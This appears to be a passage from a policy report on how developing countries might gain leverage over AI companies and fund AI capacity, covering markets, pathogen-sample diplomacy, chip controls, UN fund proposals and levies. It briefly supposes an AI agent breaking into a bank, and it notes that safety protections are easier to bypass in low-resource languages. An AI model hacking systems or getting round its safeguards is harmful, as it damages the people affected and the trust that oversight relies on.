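The people who label data and rate models' answers do important work, but they are relatively easy to replace. In 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly left Kenya, and its workers there lost their income. If one country sets rules on pay or working conditions, companies might leave it too. Rules adopted by Kenya, India and the Philippines together would be harder to avoid, though companies can also give more of the work to AI.

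### Markets and public contracts

A large country can use access to its market as leverage without joining a bloc. In 2024 Nigeria's competition authority fined Meta $220 million over its handling of users' data. Meta warned in court papers that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. It lost its appeal in 2025, and both services stayed.

A small country would probably lose such a contest. Suppose a switch-off system of the kind Barbados wants would cost a company $30 million a year, and the company earns a profit of $2 million a year in a typical small market. It would leave a single country that insisted on the system. If sixteen countries insisted together, the company would have $32 million in annual profit at stake and would do better to comply. This works only if one system can serve all sixteen, because if each country writes its own specification, the cost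 rises with every member and joining forces gains nothing.

Public contracts are the easiest place to start because a government can set conditions on its own purchases without passing a regulatory law. Latin American and Caribbean countries have bought vaccines jointly through the Pan American Health Organization since the late 1970s, and a small island pays the same price as Brazil. A similar fund for AI services could require incident notices, tests in local languages and a switch-off clause in every contract.

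### Rival suppliers and UN votes

The freedom to buy elsewhere is the one form of leverage that almost every state has. In July 2026, Chinese models with published weights drew about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, while American developers had 33%. Akimitsu cautions that this is a snapshot of a single platform. Still, an American company that cuts off a ministry or doubles the price it charges now risks losing that customer to a competitor. Switching can take days for a simple chatbot but many months for a hospital system.

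Governments have fewer choices further up the supply chain. One company supplies about 86% of AI chips, so a government that switches to another AI model may still depend on that company's chips.

A single vote in the UN General Assembly carries little weight, but a hundred can be enough to pass a resolution. Powerful states may reward countries for their votes. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% while it sat on the Security Council. This suggests that a government can trade its vote for aid, which a bloc has to prevent its members from doing.

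| Source of leverage | Concentrated? | Easy to replace? | When buyers feel it | Cost to the user | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Highly | Increasingly | After months | Lost exports, offset for a time by price | DR Congo alone |
| Copper | No | Yes | After months | Lost exports | A large cartel at best |
| Sites and power | No | Before construction | Over years | Lost investment | One state, better with neighbours |
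| Data and data workers | No | Mostly | After months | Lost wages, poorer local models | A group of states |
| Markets and contracts | In a few large countries | Partly | Within months | Possible loss of services | Large states alone, small ones together |
| Rival suppliers | Two countries build most models | Depends on the use | Days to months | Switching, sometimes a weaker model | One state |
| UN votes | No | Not in the Assembly | Within weeks | Pressure on aid and trade | A bloc |

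### Trading pathogens for vaccines

Developing countries have bargained in a similar way over virus samples. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might never be able to get. In 2011 governments agreed on a framework for pandemic flu, under which manufacturers that use WHO's samples pay a yearly contribution and promise WHO vaccines or other help.

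In talks on a wider pandemic agreement, African states and the Group for Equity, an alliance of developing countries from several regions, asked for the same principle to cover other dangerous pathogens. They offered quick access to samples and genetic sequences. The European Union, Britain, Japan and Switzerland, home to large drug companies, wanted that access without conditions that might deter research. The United States left the talks in January 2025, when President Trump announced its withdrawal from WHO.

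Governments adopted the agreement in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions. Manufacturers that join its system would make 20% of their production of pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produce it. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices.

The agreement left the terms of the exchange to an annex, which the World Health Assembly asked to receive by May 2026. Negotiators entered that year, nineteen years after Indonesia's refusal, still without agreed terms for pathogens other than influenza. They disagreed over whether everyone who downloads a sequence must register and accept conditions, how binding the companies' contracts should be, and what poorer countries should get between pandemics. No government can sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex, and 60 must then ratify it before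 it takes effect.

Pathogen samples meet the first three tests better than cobalt does. The country where an outbreak starts has the first samples, they have no substitute, and vaccine makers need them within days. But withholding them would do terrible harm to the country's own people, who need the vaccine too. Sharing can also hurt the country, as when many governments banned travel from southern Africa after South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in 2021.

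AI companies need little that is as hard to get elsewhere as pathogen samples. The nearest equivalent may be evidence of an incident. If an AI agent broke into a bank in Bridgetown, the bank would have records of the attack that the agent's developer might lack, and Barbados could trade them for the developer's findings. The pathogen talks also suggest settling the terms before sharing, because a published sequence, like a published model, cannot be recalled.

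Even this bloc's members received separate offers. In late 2025 the United States began signing health agreements with individual African governments that paired aid with promises to share samples and outbreak data. Kenya signed one that December, and a Kenyan court soon suspended the part on transferring health data. A drug company that can get samples through such agreements has less reason to accept WHO's terms.

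### Leverage over developing countries

Powerful states and companies have more leverage than developing countries. Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips, and the United States can control their export because making them depends on American technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have exempted 18 allies and capped sales of advanced AI chips to most other countries. The Trump administration scrapped the rule before it took effect, but kept the power to license chip exports.

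That power can take away a buyer's freedom to choose its supplier. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to give up Chinese equipment and investments under American pressure, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. A licence refusal works slowly because a country's existing chips keep running, and it costs American companies sales that Chinese ones may pick up, but the buyer usually has more to lose.

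Withdrawing a service works much faster. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Employees lost their email. Microsoft restored the service within days, after Nayara went to court. India had not adopted the sanctions, and the refinery was in India.

Holding a model's weights protects a country against that kind of cut-off, but not against pressure through aid or debt. Zambia defaulted in 2020 and needed the consent of a creditor committee that China and France co-chaired. Even without a threat, a finance minister who is waiting for a creditor's consent will notice when a diplomat is about to vote against that creditor on AI.

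### Access and control

Most of this leverage can get a country better access to AI, such as a lower price, a local data centre or training for officials. Much less of it can change how companies build frontier models. Neither a cobalt ban, a strike by data workers in one country, nor a ministry's switch to another chatbot would delay a training run.

Market rules come closest to giving developing countries leverage over frontier AI. If a large group of states bought only models that independent testers had examined, developers would have a reason to arrange the tests before selling there. But the rules would apply only to sales, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

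Hosting data centres could give countries more leverage if frontier training moved there. The United Arab Emirates is hosting a very large data centre for OpenAI and its partners, and could in principle require the operators to report big training runs. But it holds the chips under American licence and has strong reasons to keep the operators happy. Most large clusters are still in the United States, where no other government can set such a condition.

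Having a choice of suppliers can even work against a government's control over AI. Threatening to move to a rival helps a government get a discount, but it doesn't help the government get careful testing if the rival tests less, and switching would reward the rival for doing so.

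## What could developing countries realistically demand in AI finance?

Most of the access to AI that developing countries want costs money. At least five proposals for raising or organising that money were public by December 2026.

| Proposal | Amount | Who would pay | Who would manage it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | $3bn | Governments, foundations and companies, voluntarily | An administrator, guided by donors, UN bodies and recipients | Proposed; no known pledges |
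| Africa AI Fund | $60bn | Public, private and philanthropic sources | Not specified at launch | Announced in April 2025 |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $1bn a year for ten years | Holders of existing public and private capital | African Development Bank and UN Development Programme | First five countries still to begin in October 2026 |
| Antalya AI Pledge | None | Signatories, if they choose | Nobody; a UN-convened initiative reviews progress | Open to signatories since COP31 |
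| Global AI hub | None | Not specified | A centre with a network of experts | Proposed in 2025 |

### The proposals

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund in September 2024. That month governments asked António Guterres to suggest ways to finance AI capacity, but only "voluntary" ones, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*.

Guterres replied with the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which sorts countries into five tiers. Bottom-tier countries have unreliable electricity and internet, few specialists and usually no AI strategy, while top-tier countries train their own large models. He proposed a fund of $1 billion to $3 billion to help a group of bottom-tier countries move up a tier within two to four years.

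By February 2026 he had settled on $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). The comparison holds only for companies with annual revenue above $300 billion, of which there are several.

Donors have been harder to find. In September 2025 Guterres promised to begin consultations on the fund soon, according to a UN text of his speech. The following July he was about to present recommendations, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The fund was still a proposal when he spoke in Bridgetown in November 2026, and no government or company appears to have pledged money to it since.

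At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African leaders resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, twenty times the UN target, without saying how much each source would provide. Three months later Guterres warned that sponsors had announced several AI funds without clearly identifying where the money would come from, though he did not name them. He also calculated that even if the Kigali fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements. Caribbean and Pacific islands therefore have more reason than African states to want a UN fund.

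The AI 10 Billion Initiative, which its partners launched in Nairobi in February 2026, would draw on existing capital rather than create a $10 billion fund. UNDP (2026), the UN's development agency, describes the plan as "orchestrating" $1 billion a year from governments, development banks and private investors. The partners will study where AI could raise a country's productivity, prepare projects for financing and bring investors together. In October they still planned to begin with five unnamed countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027. They link the initiative to a projected $1 trillion increase in Africa's economic output by 2035. That increase is a hundred times the money they hope to organise, so the initiative could produce only a small part of it at any plausible rate of return.

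Signatories of COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* promise mainly to limit AI's environmental impact. They also promise to mobilise finance, training and computing capacity for using AI against climate change, particularly in developing countries. They specify no amounts, and affirm that the pledge's aims "create no new obligations". Governments can tick boxes in an annex to indicate further voluntary commitments. The pledge invites signatories to review progress at each COP until 2030.

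UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, suggested an AI hub modelled on the UN Climate Technology Centre and Network. Developing countries ask the climate centre for technical help, and it finds them experts, typically spending up to $250,000 per request. An AI hub could answer one request of that size from each of the 43 least developed countries for less than $11 million.

### What the money would buy

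In a brief on building AI capacity published on 22 November 2026, the UN's Scientific Panel on AI concluded that countries do not need a frontier model to benefit from AI. They can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Systems designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

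Data may be the best thing to fund. The panel found that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. A collection of recorded Hausa speech could help train a farm advice line, a clinic's dictation system and several later models. A company has little reason to pay for a collection its rivals can also use, so this work is well suited to public funding.

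Local testing also needs public money. Users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages that have little training data. A health ministry with test questions written by native speakers could find such problems before putting a chatbot in its clinics. Even among the mostly rich members of the OECD, 83% have a body responsible for public-sector AI, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment, according to *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026).

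Countries also need people who can use the data and run the tests. Guterres reported that 84% of least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024. Morocco plans to train and certify 200,000 people by 2030, forty times the number of places China has offered to all developing countries. But trained people may emigrate, and there is little evidence that short courses work. Guterres reports that more than 87% of graduates of a German programme implemented national AI strategies within 18 months, but an official can hardly implement a national strategy alone.

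Computing power is scarce too. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and only 5% of its AI specialists can get the compute they need, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Commission for Global AI Governance*. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) explains that the compute needed for a given ability falls over time, while the amount used to train the most advanced models keeps rising. A fund would therefore do better to pay for adapting existing models than for trying to train the most advanced ones.

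Suppose a university can rent AI chips for $2.50 an hour. With $1 million it could buy 400,000 chip-hours, enough to keep about 45 chips running all year. If adapting an open model to a new language takes 4,000 chip-hours, it could make 100 attempts.

A $3 billion fund shared equally among the least developed countries over four years would give each about $17 million a year. That could pay for language data, test sets, training and rented chips, but not a large data centre.

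### Would private investment and cheaper models do more?

Companies can invest far more than any aid agency, and some developers release capable models for free. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* puts the cost of running DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model from early 2025, at about 3% of the cost of running rival closed models. As prices fall, a government that waits may get cheaply what a fund would have paid much more for earlier.

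People in developing countries are also adopting AI without a fund. Boechat reports that 16.2% of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI from April to June 2026, compared with 28.8% in the Global North. Companies have a commercial reason to close that gap. Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needed to spread faster in the Global South.

Private investment and cheap models will probably do more than a fund for middle-income countries with reliable electricity. They will do much less for countries in the bottom tiers, where Guterres's report finds that returns are often too low to attract private capital. Climate lenders likewise favoured countries that could repay. Cheaper models also do not help the 24% of people worldwide who were still offline in 2026, and African developers still struggle to get chips and cloud services, according to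 Brookings.

Private investment can also leave a country dependent on foreign technology. A local company may build a data centre that still relies on Nvidia chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models, as Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* points out. Grants from a fund would create the same dependence if recipients spent them on those products and services.

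The strongest argument for a fund is that it would pay for what the market neglects, mainly basic capacity in the poorest countries, and language data and tests that any country can reuse.

### A levy on AI investment

*Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $740 billion of capital spending that year. A $3 billion fund would be about 0.4% of that, or a day and a half of their spending. A small compulsory levy would give the fund an income without repeated appeals:

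yearly income = 0.1% × $740 billion = $0.74 billion

Amazon would pay about $220 million, Alphabet $205 million, Microsoft $170 million and Meta $145 million. The fund would reach $3 billion in about four years if spending stayed at this level.

The UN has no power to tax companies. The United States could tax these four because they are American, but its government rejects global AI rules and is unlikely to tax its own industry for a UN fund. A country that hosts a data centre could tax what the developer spends there, but the developer might build the next one elsewhere.

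Developing countries could instead tax what the companies sell to them. Several governments have taxed digital services, but American pressure has made these taxes hard to keep. In June 2025 Canada cancelled its digital services tax two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A small country would have much more trouble resisting such pressure. Companies might also pass the cost on to customers in the countries that the fund was supposed to help.

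The companies could afford a 0.1% levy, but they would worry that governments would raise the rate once they had a way to collect the levy. They could also object that it would fall on investment before the investment had earned any profit, and would not cover Chinese rivals or firms that build data centres to rent out. Finance ministries would rather keep new tax revenue at home.

Guterres proposed a voluntary alternative, in which large technology platforms would donate 0.01 to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $10 trillion at the lower one. A company that stayed out would still gain from any new markets the fund created, so each company has a reason to let the others pay.

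His report cites the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency, as a successful model. Governments join by choice, but passengers flying from participating countries have to pay. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, an average of about $130 million a year. At that rate, an AI fund would need about 23 years to collect $3 billion.

### Terms worth demanding

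Climate finance promises were kept better when they had a date, named who would pay and clearly defined what counted. Reserving a share of the money for the poorest countries helped them get some of it. The AI proposals mostly lack these features.

| Proposal | Date | Named payers | What counts | Place for the poorest countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | None for donors | No | Contributions to one fund | Priority, and recipients on the steering committee |
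| Africa AI Fund | None | No | Unclear | African countries only |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | Ten-year programme | No | Existing capital | African countries only |
| Antalya AI Pledge | Yearly reviews to 2030 | No | Almost any support | A mention |
| Global AI hub | None | No | Undecided | Undecided |

The UN fund has the best design, because outsiders could easily count payments into a single fund and Guterres wants to make the contributions public. The AI 10 Billion Initiative has the same weakness as the Baku climate goal, since its partners could report success by counting money that investors would have spent anyway. The Antalya pledge does not require its signatories to give anything.

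A bloc should also settle how to count non-cash contributions. Guterres wants companies to contribute computing credits and training as well as cash. If a company donates credits with a list price of $100 million that cost it $40 million to provide, recording them at $100 million would inflate the fund's total, much as counting loans at face value inflates climate finance totals. The credits may also tie the recipient to that company's services.

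Vaccine bonds are a better precedent for firm commitments. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, investors buy bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, gets the cash at once. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years. If donors to an AI fund pledged $100 million a year for ten years, the fund could raise about $811 million immediately at 4% interest, and the other $189 million would go to interest.

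Guterres suggests using such bonds for data centres. They make more sense for training and language data, because donors would still be paying for a data centre's chips long after the chips were obsolete. He also suggests that creditors could cancel debt if the debtor invested an equal amount in AI, but this would provide no new cash to a government that had already stopped paying its debts.

Even with good terms, $3 billion is probably too much to expect at first. Donors have promised only about $800 million for loss and damage after decades of campaigning, and aid budgets are shrinking. A bloc could more realistically ask for a first round of $300 million in binding pledges, with a fixed date for the next round. If the fund reserved it all for the least developed countries, each would get about $7 million. Most donors could probably afford an AI hub on the climate centre's model, so a bloc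 could ask for one without waiting for the fund.
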